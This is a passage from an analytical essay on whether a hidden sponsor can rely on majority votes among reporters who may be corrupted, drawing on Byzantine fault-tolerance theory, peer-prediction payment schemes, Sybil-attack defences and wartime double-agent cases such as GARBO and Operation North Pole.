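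A *mobile* adversary can also release members it has corrupted and corrupt others. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, compare this to a virus that moves through a network. Every machine may eventually be infected, as long as only a limited share are infected at any one time.

Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, calculate how many members a network needs if they only have to end up with numbers close to each other. In each round, the adversary controls up to f members and has just released up to f more. The total number of members, n, must exceed a threshold. Each controlled member can tell different people different things and adds three to that threshold. The amount a released member adds depends on his condition.

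| Condition of a released member | Adds | n must exceed | Most that eleven members can withstand at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows he was under control and stays silent for a round | 1 | 4f | 2 |
| He doesn't know, and sends everyone the same corrupted answer | 2 | 5f | 2 |
| He doesn't know, and sends out messages that the adversary prepared | 3 | 6f | 1 |

If control can pass between members only along with a message, n > 3f is still enough, and eleven members can withstand three.

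A network can therefore survive even if the adversary captures every member at one time or another, but only if something makes the captured members honest again. Ostrovsky and Yung assume that the defenders detect infections as fast as the adversary spreads them, which a sponsor would find difficult. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, avoid that assumption by restoring every server on a schedule, whether or not it seems faulty. Each server has a chip that protects its secret key, some memory that the attacker can't rewrite, and a timer that hands control to a recovery program. Castro and Liskov expect these protections to hold when the attacker has no physical access to the machine. A controller who has arrested an agent has physical access to him, and the agent has no protected copy of his original loyalties from which they could be restored.

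The nearest equivalent for people would be to replace reporters on a schedule, but the replacements may not be honest either. Begoum describes a "stake-out", in which a service works out whom its rival is likely to recruit, recruits those people first, and waits.

### Doubled operatives who mostly tell the truth

A doubled operative who often lied would soon lose the sponsor's trust, so his controller has to give him accurate material. Begoum says Soviet services would sacrifice valuable information to build confidence in an important double agent. Several of the uses Begoum lists for such agents require no false reports. The controller can learn what the other service wants to know and how it trains and equips its people, or he can keep its officers busy.

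Modellers can reply that a component with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including its job, so their definition already covers a corrupted operative who still does the job. Castro and Liskov's system restores servers on a schedule because a broken one may appear to behave properly. For the same reason, the results on voting show how to tolerate false reporters, but not how to expose them.

The reply is correct about protecting the sponsor's conclusion, but it does not address leaks of the sponsor's questions. A doubled operative also tells his controller what the sponsor asked, and a question about a particular bridge may reveal where an army intends to cross. Recruiting more reporters, the standard remedy for lies, makes such leaks more likely. If each reporter has an independent 5 per cent chance of being under an opponent's control, the chance that at least one is passing on the sponsor's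 questions is 14 per cent with three reporters, 43 per cent with eleven and 66 per cent with twenty-one.

In these models, a sponsor who has identified a false reporter also has little reason to do anything but ignore him. Begoum notes that services sometimes keep running an agent they know the other side has turned. They may do this to keep a captured man alive or to study the material the opponent passes through him.

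### Honest people who make the same mistake

In theory, majority votes are very accurate because honest reporters are assumed to err independently. The best evidence against that assumption comes from software. Engineers had hoped to make programs more reliable by having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

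Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, told them not to discuss it with each other, and received 27 programs. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each had passed 200 randomly generated tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already been tested on several million.

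Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right about 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent.

Separating the programmers didn't prevent this. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer's work contained several. The programmers had apparently made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between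 them could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

The published counts also show that shared errors make voting less effective. A program picked at random failed about 702 times in a million. In a group of three picked at random, at least two failed together about 37 times in a million, which left no correct majority. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about once in a million. Voting therefore made the system about 19 times as reliable as a single program, rather than the several hundred times an engineer who assumed independence would have expected.

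Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the problem they studied and don't claim that voting is useless. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Butler and Finelli argue more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence where a system must almost never fail. The question is topical again because language models have made programs easy to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program.

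Shared errors would have the same effect in the bridge example. Suppose all eleven reporters are honest and each is right 80 per cent of the time, but one day in ten fog misleads all of them at once. On clear days they err independently, and each is right eight times in nine. The majority is then right just under 90 per cent of the time, compared with 98.8 per cent if the reporters always erred independently. Adding a thousand more people on the same riverbank would not raise this figure above 90 per cent.

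A modeller could define f, the number of faulty participants, to include everyone who is wrong for any reason. The theorems would still be true, but if fog misled all eleven reporters, f would be eleven and the theorems would guarantee nothing. Knight and Leveson point to a better approach from hardware engineering, where engineers look for causes that could disable several parts together and change the design to avoid them. A sponsor would likewise have to check whether its reporters depend on the same view, rumour or newspaper before counting them as eleven independent sources. Recruiting them in different towns would not ensure independence, just as using programmers from two universities did not ensure it in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

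### Reporters who respond to pay and fear

The threshold models also leave out the many people whose honesty depends on what they stand to gain or lose.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic participants follow the rules even when they would gain by breaking them. Rational ones break the rules only if they gain by it, according to preferences that the designer knows. Byzantine ones may do anything, either because they are broken or because they want something the designer doesn't know about. Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service on this model, in which users store copies of one another's files. It works even if nobody is altruistic, provided that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n users are Byzantine, for example three out of eleven.

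The service deters bad behaviour by penalising it. If a user signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data under his signature, the two messages prove his fault and other users can punish him. Silence is harder to punish, because someone who received no reply can't easily prove it to a third party. Users therefore refuse service to anyone who fails to send them an expected message, and can impose extra work on anyone whose messages arrive late.

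A fabricator who wants money fits the rational category fairly well. A doubled operative may also be acting rationally, since he wants to stay out of prison, but the sponsor doesn't know his motive and has to count him as Byzantine. Aiyer and colleagues also put participants who collude in that category, and they assume that a trusted authority decides who may join. Their model deals well with participants motivated by greed but does little to solve the problem of the controller.

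A sponsor that can't check the facts might still try to pay for honesty by comparing its reporters' answers, but simply rewarding agreement doesn't work. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of a reviewer who has had a bad experience with a product but thinks the next reviewer has a 54 per cent chance of a good one. If she is paid for agreeing, she will say that hers was good. Their method, *peer prediction*, pays her for how well her report helps predict the next one. Her bad experience raises the chance of a second bad one from 35 to 46 per cent, and under the payment formula she expects to earn more by reporting it honestly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have since applied the method to evaluating and training language models.

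*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) works through an example with prices. Alice hires a plumber and reports whether his work was good. She earns money only if another customer's report matches hers: $1.54 if both say "good" and $2.62 if both say "bad". If his work was good, she thinks there is an 87 per cent chance that the other customer was satisfied. An honest report earns her 0.87 × $1.54, or $1.34 on average, and a lie earns 0.13 × $2.62, or $0.34. If his work was bad, honesty earns $1.60 and lying $0.60, so in either case she earns a dollar more on average by telling the truth.

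This scheme, which is meant to reward truth, works only if the other customer is honest. If all the customers agree to say "bad" whatever happens, each collects $2.62 every time, nearly twice the roughly $1.40 they would earn on average by being honest.

Jurca and Faltings repair the scheme by comparing each report with at least four others and paying more when all but one of them match. Even a good plumber sometimes does poor work, so some disagreement among customers suggests honest reporting, and customers who always agree earn less. However, Jurca and Faltings say that resisting collusion is clearly impossible if one agent controls all the identities. The repair also would not suit a question about a bridge that everyone can see clearly, because eleven honest people should then give the same answer.

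Experiments with real people have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a study by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. The workers soon began to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and a control group on fixed pay told the truth more often. According to the review, this game was very easy to exploit and telling the truth took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. Karger and colleagues had more success with a related method, in which they asked 1,284 people to make forecasts and told some of them that they would earn most by predicting the answers of a separate group of expert forecasters. These participants were nearly as accurate as others paid for being right. But the researchers had good reason to trust the experts, and a sponsor with such a reference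 group would have little need of peer prediction.

Payments must also outweigh whatever a reporter gains by lying. Alice loses only a dollar by filing a false report, so the plumber could bribe her with two. A sponsor can multiply all its payments to counter a small bribe, but it is hard to see what sum would outweigh a threat to a reporter's family.

### Opponents who are short of time and staff

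The theorems also assume an opponent who can choose his victims freely and coordinate them perfectly. In Begoum's account, controllers are more limited. Directing even one double agent takes a great deal of time and skill, and supervising his contacts with the other side usually takes many people. Deceiving a foreign government about national intentions often needs approval at the highest level. Complete physical control of an agent is rare in peacetime, and clumsy pressure may drive him to confess to the other side. Getting six such agents to keep up a consistent story about a bridge for months would therefore be difficult. Jin and colleagues likewise call it "perhaps overly pessimistic" to assume a corrupt party with unlimited computing power.

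Modellers can answer that a guarantee against an unlimited opponent also holds against a limited one. Eleven reporters who can withstand five perfect liars can also withstand five clumsy ones, and the sponsor has only paid for some people it may not have needed. The sceptics have a stronger case against the impossibility results, which prove that some strategy would defeat the sponsor, because a real controller may not be able to find that strategy or carry it out. The attack on the ring of 100 works only if he can reach the right people, but telling six men to say "open" takes almost no planning once he controls them.

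Researchers can get better results by assuming a weaker opponent, but those results hold only if the assumption does. Jin and colleagues cite work by Mukwembi and Mukwembi that assumes corrupt members always vouch for each other, on the theory that none of them wants to expose the rest. In many networks, a fast method can then establish whether one member is honest and work out everyone else from there. A controller can defeat this method by ordering his people to denounce each other, and the best attacks that Jin and colleagues describe depend on that tactic.

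More realistic assumptions can also make matters worse for the sponsor. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that corruption is common in real networks, where it is often hard to identify even one honest member. They suggest several reasons. Honest auditors may be unable to judge their neighbours accurately, the central agency may not receive everyone's reports, and more than half of the members may be corrupt. A small group at the top, such as a president and a legislature, may be corrupt together and beyond the reach of any outside auditor.

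They also concede that the central agency may itself be corrupt. Begoum distinguishes double agents from "penetrations", whom an opponent normally places inside an intelligence service as officers or staff. An opponent who controls the person reading the reports can suppress or rewrite the honest ones, however many there are.

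## Does an adversary capture part of a network or all of it?

An opponent can gain nearly as much by taking over all the operatives as by corrupting the person who reads their reports, and several security services have come close to taking over all of an enemy's operatives. No fault-tolerance threshold covers this case, because each applies only when the number of corrupted members, f, stays below some share of the total, n.

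There is some historical evidence on how often this happens. Most of it concerns states at war, and much of it comes from the people who did the capturing.

### The German network in Britain

The fullest account is J. C. Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), which he wrote as a secret report in 1945. Masterman was an Oxford historian who chaired the committee that coordinated Britain's double agents in the Second World War. He says that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country", and admits that the claim is staggering at first.

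The claim covers only agents' reports, and only from the fall of France in 1940 to the return of British armies there in 1944. Germany also learned about Britain from aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies. The controlled share of agents' reports in that period seems to have been close to 100 per cent. The most likely exception is a man known as Ter Braak, who took lodgings in Cambridge in November 1940 and killed himself when his money ran out. Masterman thinks he parachuted in, escaped capture and never managed to contact Germany.

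The network was so small to begin with that turning one agent captured almost all of it. According to Downing's *The spies who never were*, the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, had only one agent in Britain when France fell. He was Arthur Owens, an electrical engineer whom the British called SNOW. Masterman mentions a few others but regards SNOW as the linchpin. The police detained Owens when war broke out. He revealed where he had hidden his transmitter and sent his first message under British direction from a cell in Wandsworth Prison.

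The Germans then sent more agents, as someone relying on a threshold would recommend. Over 25 landed between September and November 1940, mostly by parachute or small boat. If most had stayed free and reported honestly, they would have outnumbered SNOW and his associates many times over. But the Germans had prepared the new agents' identity papers from details that SNOW had sent, so the British knew what to look for. Few of the new agents could have made their radios work without help from British technicians.

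MI5, the British security service, did not need to turn every German spy it caught. A spy who refused to work for the British sent nothing to Germany from prison, so the Germans heard only from those who had agreed. MI5 could use a man only if it caught him quickly, hardly anyone saw the capture, he agreed to cooperate and it understood his code. Many cases failed one of these conditions. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 3)* reports that Britain executed sixteen spies in all, nine of them between December 1940 and December 1941.

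The British assumed that the Germans would compare the reports. Masterman's committee met every week from January 1941 until May 1945, and no message could go out without approval. The committee removed glaring contradictions between agents' reports and made sure the reports didn't resemble each other too closely.

The Germans seem to have checked less than the British feared. Each Abwehr officer could recruit and run his own agents, and his prestige depended on them, so he defended them when Berlin had doubts. He often forwarded their reports without examining them closely. MI5 made deliberate blunders in running one agent, a Belgian seaman codenamed SCRUFFY. It hoped the Germans would realise that he was under British control and conclude that the better-run agents were genuine. The Germans went on trusting him, and MI5 dropped the case.

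Events sometimes appeared to confirm the false reports. Late in the war, an agent codenamed TATE told the Germans about minefields that did not exist. The British let him report the loss of real U-boats, sunk by other means, before the Germans knew the details. Red Cross news of the surviving crews later supported his reports. Then a U-boat reported that a mine had crippled it in the same general area, and Germany closed 3,600 square miles of sea to its submarines.

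Nothing exposed the system during the war. Hamburg was still encouraging TATE to keep in touch on 2 May 1945, hours before the city fell. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the historian Thaddeus Holt, who notes that the Abwehr never became suspicious when some agents stayed on the air for very long periods without interference. One of them used a powerful 100-watt set. The Abwehr could have asked why the British had not found it, a clue that had been available for years and did not depend on anything the agent said.

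### GARBO's invented agents

The agent with the powerful set was Juan Pujol García, codenamed GARBO, who carried out the most successful Sybil attack on record against an intelligence service. Pujol, a Spaniard, offered to spy for Britain in January 1941. When the British turned him down, he went to the Germans, intending to deceive them. From July he wrote to them from Lisbon as if he were in England, relying on a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable. The Germans trusted him even though his expense accounts made little sense, since he could not convert pence into shillings.

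Juan Pujol (GARBO) had already invented three sub-agents when the British brought him to London in April 1942. He and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, added many more. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* gives the total as twenty-seven by 1944, and MI5 gives twenty-eight. Spartacus Educational's *Juan Pujol (GARBO)* quotes an account in which the Germans believed in fourteen sub-agents and eleven well-placed contacts. The sources may differ in whom they count as an agent. If the Germans had taken a majority vote, Pujol and twenty-eight invented sub-agents could have outvoted twenty-eight honest reporters.

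The invented agents supported one another in ordinary ways. One had a brother who joined the network, and another was a seaman who supposedly carried documents to Lisbon. Some wrote to the Germans directly, so their reports appeared to come from separate people, although all of them received instructions through GARBO. The man in Liverpool fell ill and died just before he could have seen too much of the preparations for the invasion of North Africa. MI5 placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow.

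Computer scientists try to deter Sybil attacks by requiring resources for each identity. The Germans did the reverse, paying salaries and expenses to people who did not exist. They paid GARBO around £31,000, according to the account that Spartacus Educational quotes. Masterman estimates they spent about £85,000 on their whole network in Britain, so GARBO may have received more than a third of that.

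MI5's *Agent GARBO* says that Pujol and Harris wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words. It cites the official history's judgement that the Germans, in Spain at least, received so much material from this network that they stopped trying to send anyone else. Masterman had expected this, and lists it as the chief counter-espionage benefit of running double agents. A sponsor that believes its network is excellent has no reason to recruit more reporters, which is the standard remedy for too many liars.

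### How one capture leads to the next

Recruiting might not have helped the Germans anyway, because the British kept capturing their new agents. The Germans often gave a spy an emergency contact, and Masterman says this was almost always a man the British already controlled. When an agent codenamed SUMMER landed in September 1940, the Germans told SNOW by radio to look after him. The British already held SUMMER, who had told them that a friend, TATE, would follow, partly in return for a promise to spare TATE's life.

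A captured agent's payments and codes can also expose other parts of the network. The Germans told SNOW to work with a photographer they had coerced into spying, and arranged for a woman near Bournemouth to pay SNOW, which led MI5 to both. The code they gave him was the basis of several others, so it also helped the British read messages unrelated to him.

An example shows why such links matter so much to a threshold. Suppose each of eleven operatives has an independent 14.5 per cent chance of being under an opponent's control. On average 1.6 of them are captured, and the chance that six or more are captured is only about 0.2 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the opponent obtains a codebook or a list of payments that gives him control of all eleven, and that otherwise each has an independent 5 per cent chance of capture. The average is still 1.6, but the chance that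 six or more are captured is about 10 per cent, some 45 times as high.

Adding reporters makes the difference larger. With twenty-one operatives, the chance of a false majority falls to about one in 20,000 if captures are independent, but stays at 10 per cent if one codebook can still expose them all.

Suspicion can also spread back through the links in a captured network, as the British discovered early in 1941. SNOW went to Lisbon to meet his German controller, and on his return he said that the man had accused him of working for the British and that he had confessed everything. A colleague codenamed CELERY had gone with him and spent about three weeks in Germany, where he survived a severe interrogation. The Germans had also given SNOW £10,000, which would be odd if he had just confessed. Masterman thinks SNOW probably invented the confession because his position had become too complicated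 for him, but MI5 never settled the matter.

MI5 closed down SNOW, CELERY and two other agents, and it might have lost many more. TATE had received £100 through SNOW, and SNOW had supplied the details on other agents' identity papers. If the Germans had concluded that SNOW was false and followed those connections, they could have come to doubt almost every agent they had sent. But they went on paying TATE. MI5 made it a rule to keep its double agents as separate as possible, as an honest network would, so that the exposure of one would not expose the others.

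### Captured radios in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, the Germans ran an operation against the British like the one the British were running against them. They called it North Pole or *Englandspiel*, the England Game. The Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent agents to support resistance in occupied Europe, dropped Thijs Taconis and his radio operator, Huub Lauwers, into the Netherlands in November 1941. The Germans caught Lauwers on 6 March 1942 and Taconis three days later, according to Blackwell's synopsis of a book on the operation.

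The Germans made Lauwers transmit to London. SOE had given its operators security checks, small agreed features that an operator could leave out of a message to signal duress. Lauwers left his out, but SOE failed to act on it. London soon told him to receive another agent, who was captured as soon as he arrived on 27 March, and more agents followed. The Independent says that London even radioed one operator to remind him to use his security checks, which revealed to the Germans that such checks existed.

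This was a worse failure than the German one in Britain, because SOE had agreed on a signal in advance and received it, whereas the Germans would have had to infer from indirect evidence that their agents were false. Comparing the agents with one another would only have reassured London, since the Germans were writing all the messages.

A later test also correctly indicated that a German was operating the radio. Engineering News' *Operation North Pole II* (2018) describes how a sceptic in London had an SOE operator end a transmission with "HH", for "Heil Hitler", as a German operator would. The reply also ended with "HH". SOE's staff still would not accept the result, perhaps because that meant admitting a disaster.

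The operation collapsed after prisoners escaped and two of them reached Britain. According to a German message of 24 November 1943, in a CIA file on the case, an escape had made the outlook for eleven radio links with the British practically hopeless. Hermann Giskes, who ran the operation, later sent SOE a mocking farewell about "our long and successful cooperation as your sole agents".

The phrase "sole agents" may be a boast, but it is close to what historians describe. World of Books' *Soe in the Low Countries*, a bookseller's summary of M. R. D. Foot's official history, says that the Germans effectively controlled the entire Dutch resistance organisation and received every consignment of agents and equipment. Sending more agents therefore gave the Germans more radios. The summary lists treachery in London, incompetence in the field and poor security procedures as rival explanations for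 the German control.

### A false volunteer and his witnesses

By the 1980s, intelligence services knew these stories well, and the CIA employed people to look for double agents. The KGB, the Soviet security service, still deceived the CIA for three years. *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025) reconstructs the case from public sources.

In June 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA counter-intelligence officer, sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen Soviet citizens who were secretly working for the United States. The KGB arrested them over the next eighteen months or so, and then had to keep the CIA from learning who had betrayed them. In May 1987 a KGB officer named Aleksandr Zhomov approached the CIA's Moscow chief on an overnight train and offered to spy. The CIA called him GTPROLOGUE.

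Zhomov soon warned that the KGB was about to send false volunteers to waste the CIA's time. People matching his descriptions arrived over several months, starting in July. He also supplied an accurate list of the agents the CIA had lost, but blamed the losses on brilliant KGB surveillance and careless American methods.

The CIA did compare its sources, but the comparison misled it, because knowing that the volunteers were false made Zhomov look truthful. It kept running them because turning them away might have drawn suspicion to him, and they soon took up most of the Moscow station's time. In the computing models, a sponsor benefits from identifying a liar because it can then ignore him, but each false volunteer the CIA identified increased its trust in Zhomov, who was also lying.

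The KGB also knew how the CIA judged volunteers. Many CIA officers believed that the KGB never used its own staff as bait, because a staff officer who really defected would take too many secrets with him. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about this belief. Once the KGB knew, the CIA could no longer rely on the belief to test volunteers, because the KGB could change its habits.

Doubts about Zhomov grew slowly. His answers to hard questions were vague, and he controlled when and how the two sides made contact. In November 1989 one of his former colleagues, Sergey Papushin, defected and said Zhomov was happily married, although Zhomov had given a failing marriage as a reason for wanting to leave. By April 1990 the five people at CIA headquarters who knew of the case were holding informal polls after each exchange, and a majority judged him genuine in only about half of them.

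In July 1990 the CIA offered to smuggle Zhomov out through Estonia to Helsinki. A real defector would have had good reason to go. Zhomov did not turn up, the CIA received a note complaining that the plan was too risky, and he then appeared openly among the officers following the CIA's Moscow chief. The offer settled whether he was a real defector, which three years of comparing reports had not done. It also revealed an escape route to the KGB and gave it an altered American passport.

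Orleans does not say how many genuine agents the CIA still had in Moscow, so the share under Soviet control is unknown. He writes that Soviet, East German and Cuban double agents did the CIA particular harm in the 1980s. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who defected in 1987, told the CIA that Cuba controlled nearly all of the agency's supposed agents there. Markus Wolf, the former head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later made a similar claim about the CIA's agents in his country. If these claims are true, the captures were on the scale of the British and Dutch cases. However, both claims come from officers of the services that ran the doubles, and Wolf in particular had reason to boast.

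### Partial captures and false alarms

Other networks were only partly false, and some sponsors noticed. Ames began by selling the KGB the names of several agents whom the CIA had already correctly identified as KGB plants. In early 1985, therefore, the CIA's network in the Soviet Union had more than a dozen genuine agents and some false ones that the CIA knew about. Threshold models describe roughly this situation, and the CIA was coping with it. The KGB ended it by removing the genuine agents, which raised the share of false ones without turning anyone.

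The Germans became suspicious of some of their agents in Britain as well. In May 1942 MI5 tried to run a Belgian doctor, codenamed the WEASEL, who wrote to the Germans in secret ink. They never replied, and MI5 thought he had probably slipped a warning into his letters. In October 1941 the Germans had stopped communicating with two saboteurs, MUTT and JEFF, for more than a month, probably because they had lost confidence in them. MI5 responded by staging a small explosion at a food store in Wealdstone, north-west of London, and making sure the newspapers could report it. This persuaded the Germans to resume contact, although they had been right to doubt the two men.

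Germany tried a similar radio game against Moscow, using captured operators from the Soviet network the Germans called the Red Orchestra. Its leader in western Europe, Leopold Trepper, said after the war that he had only pretended to cooperate and had smuggled a warning to Moscow through the French Communist Party. If this is true, Moscow learned of the deception through a channel the Germans did not control. Historians have disputed his story, and he had strong reasons to defend his conduct. Soviet agents were among those who, as Begoum noted, managed to signal their capture, but that does not show that Trepper did.

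A controller who has captured every reporter may also fear that some honest ones remain. For much of the war the British believed that Germany had agents they hadn't found, who might contradict the ones they controlled. They had some reason to believe this, since the Germans had told one recruit to order late breakfasts at a London hotel until a contact approached him. The British therefore told fewer lies than they could have, and Masterman regretted the lost opportunities. So even a completely captured network can send its sponsor fairly truthful reports, as long as the controller doesn't know that he has captured all of it.

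Sponsors can also make the opposite mistake and reject honest people. James Angleton, who led the CIA's counter-intelligence staff until 1974, came to believe that nearly all Soviet volunteers and defectors were plants. In 1971 a CIA officer, Burton Gerber, reviewed sources Angleton had condemned and found that most had probably been genuine. Paul Redmond, a later head of CIA counter-intelligence, says the agency then overreacted and let controlled cases flourish. In 1989, Orleans reports, Zhomov's information apparently led the CIA to dismiss a genuine Russian source, Sergey Fedorenko, as possibly under KGB control.

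### What a fair sample would need

This record seems to count heavily against relying on thresholds. In the best-known cases, the opponent captured all or nearly all of a network, and the sponsor learned of it from an escape, a defector or a refused offer of rescue, or learned of it only after losing the war. Comparing the operatives' reports did not uncover the deception in any of these cases.

But the spy networks that people write books about are not a random sample. Suppose that opponents completely captured ten networks out of a hundred, and that historians wrote about eight of those ten and only twelve of the other ninety. Complete captures would make up 40 per cent of the published cases, four times their real share. A sponsor that quickly noticed and dropped a false agent would leave few records and little for historians to write about. Cross-checking may therefore have worked more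 often than the famous cases suggest.

Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, because historians would count a network as honest if an opponent captured all of it and nobody found out.

The British case was also unusual, as Masterman insists. After France fell, people could enter Britain legally only through a few routes, such as Sweden and Portugal, and MI5 could watch them closely. Before that, so many people came and went that he thinks it would have been presumptuous to claim control of even a large part of the German system. British codebreakers could also read enough German traffic to see that Berlin believed the reports. Masterman calls this combination extraordinary good fortune and is sure it will not occur again. He thinks spying in an enemy country is nearly hopeless in wartime but much easier in peacetime, when counter-espionage becomes very difficult. Yet he says he does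 not know what Britain's own agents in Germany achieved.

A fair sample would have to start with networks that researchers chose without knowing how each one ended, such as every network that one service ran in a given region over twenty years. For each, they would need the sponsor's payroll and the opponent's list of controlled agents, both with dates, because a network can be 10 per cent false in one year and wholly false in the next. They would also have to separate real people from invented names, or GARBO would count as more than two dozen captures. Even the British material falls short of this. Masterman mentions personal files on about 120 double agents but lists only the 39 more interesting ones, and Coldspur complains that the authorities never published a comprehensive table of the German agents they caught.

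Researchers would also have to count networks rather than agents. The British caught many of the 39 agents on Masterman's list through each other, through shared codes or through the same closed borders, so for estimating how often an opponent captures a whole network, the list is closer to one observation than to 39. The sample should also include honest agents whom the sponsor wrongly dismissed, since a service that distrusts everybody will never miss a double agent but will learn nothing from its honest agents.

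## Can a hidden sponsor tell separate people apart?

A sponsor has to know how many people are in a network before it can count their reports, whether an opponent controls part of the network or all of it. Most known methods for finding this out assume an organisation that can check documents, keep records and ask its members who their friends are, but a hidden sponsor can do few of these things.

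### One certificate for each person

The most direct defence is an authority that examines each person and gives them one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorts 90 papers that mention the problem, and finds that about half either recommend certification or offer no solution. In practice, ensuring that nobody gets two certificates requires a manual or in-person check. The authority must also detect and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

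A *personhood credential* is a newer kind of certificate, meant to show that its holder is a real person with no second credential from the same issuer, without revealing his name. World, a project formerly called Worldcoin, issues one to people who let a device scan their irises. Such a credential would force the operative who invents three friends in the town to find three real people to stand in for them.

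But it wouldn't show who wrote the reports. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked". *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study there in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This hints, but doesn't prove, that some of them got their answers elsewhere.

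Secrecy also makes identities harder to verify. If an outside body checks a reporter's documents for the sponsor, its records may link the reporter to the sponsor. Certifying reporters can also create a list of them, which compartmentation is supposed to prevent.

### Counting links to honest people

Friendships can take the place of an authority, because an adversary can invent as many people as he likes but can't so easily persuade honest people to trust them. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) proposed the first defence of this kind, and *SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) improved on it.

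Trust between identities can be drawn as a map in which each identity is a point and each relationship of trust is a link. A link between an honest person and a false identity is an *attack edge*. The adversary must win over an honest person to create each attack edge, so however many identities he invents, the same few links connect them to the honest part of the map.

The defence uses random walks to look for this thin connection. Each walk starts at an honest person and repeatedly moves to a random contact of the current person. Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* gives an upper limit of gw/h on the probability that a walk of w steps from a randomly chosen honest person crosses an attack edge, where g is the number of attack edges and h is the number of honest people. With a million honest people, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, the limit is 2 per cent.

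In SybilLimit, each participant runs many walks, and two participants accept each other if a walk from each ends on the same link and that link hasn't reached its quota of admissions. Yu reports that on several social networks with between 100,000 and a million honest members, an honest participant accepted about 95 per cent of the other honest members and about 10 to 20 false identities for each attack edge. An adversary with a million accounts but only one attack edge would get no more than those 10 to 20 accepted. Some leakage is unavoidable, because a few false identities on each link don't change the network's structure enough for anyone to notice.

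The method requires users to disclose their contacts, and each pair of contacts must confirm the link through a separate channel so that nobody can pose as a friend. The walks must also start from someone honest, because two large groups joined by a few links look alike from either side, as the two camps of five did.

It also assumes that the honest part of the map is *fast-mixing*, meaning a short walk can end up almost anywhere in it. *iPersea* (2014) cites experiments by Mohaisen and colleagues in which many real social networks mixed more slowly than these defences assume. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) adds that the defences are sensitive to community structure. A close group of honest people with few outside friends looks the same on the map as a group of invented people.

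The largest test on actual false accounts is *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011), which studied about 660,000 accounts that Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users, had banned as false. The defences look for false accounts that cluster together, but most of these had no links to each other (over 70 per cent in one place in the paper and 80 per cent in another). The largest connected group had 63,541 false accounts and 9.8 million links to ordinary users, or about 155 links per account. If every such link lets in ten or more false identities, the defences place no effective limit on a group like this.

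This is evidence against treating online friendship as a sign of trust. It is weaker evidence against Yu's method, because that method requires people to confirm their links separately, while a Renren user could befriend a stranger by accepting a request.

Yang and colleagues had more success detecting false accounts by their behaviour. False accounts sent far more friend requests than real users, and strangers accepted only 26 per cent of them, compared with 79 per cent for real users. The false accounts' friends also rarely knew each other. A detector built on such signs correctly classified about 99 per cent of 2,000 accounts that volunteers had checked. But it worked because advertisers needed an audience of thousands and Renren could compare their accounts with those of millions of ordinary users. A controller with six accounts near a bridge doesn't need to befriend anyone, and his sponsor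 has only five honest reporters to compare them with.

This defence therefore gives a hidden sponsor little protection. If its operatives have never met, the map has no links. If they work in cells, the map shows small groups with few connections between them, and an honest cell is hard to tell from an invented one. Even if the method worked as intended, it would still let in two or three false identities for each attack edge, which is harmless among a million people but could decide a vote among eleven.

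### Copied mistakes

Teachers catch copied exams by comparing the wrong answers, because two students who know the material will agree on the right ones anyway. Shared errors can likewise suggest that two reporters have a common source. A hidden sponsor can still use this method because it requires no documents and no knowledge of who knows whom.

Suppose each question has one right answer and ten wrong ones. A reporter working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the ten wrong answers at random. The alternative is that one person writes both reports and repeats himself exactly. Once the sponsor learns the truth, it can compare the two explanations:

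- Both reports are right with probability 0.8 if there is one writer, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if there are two. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of a single writer by 0.8/0.64, or 1.25.
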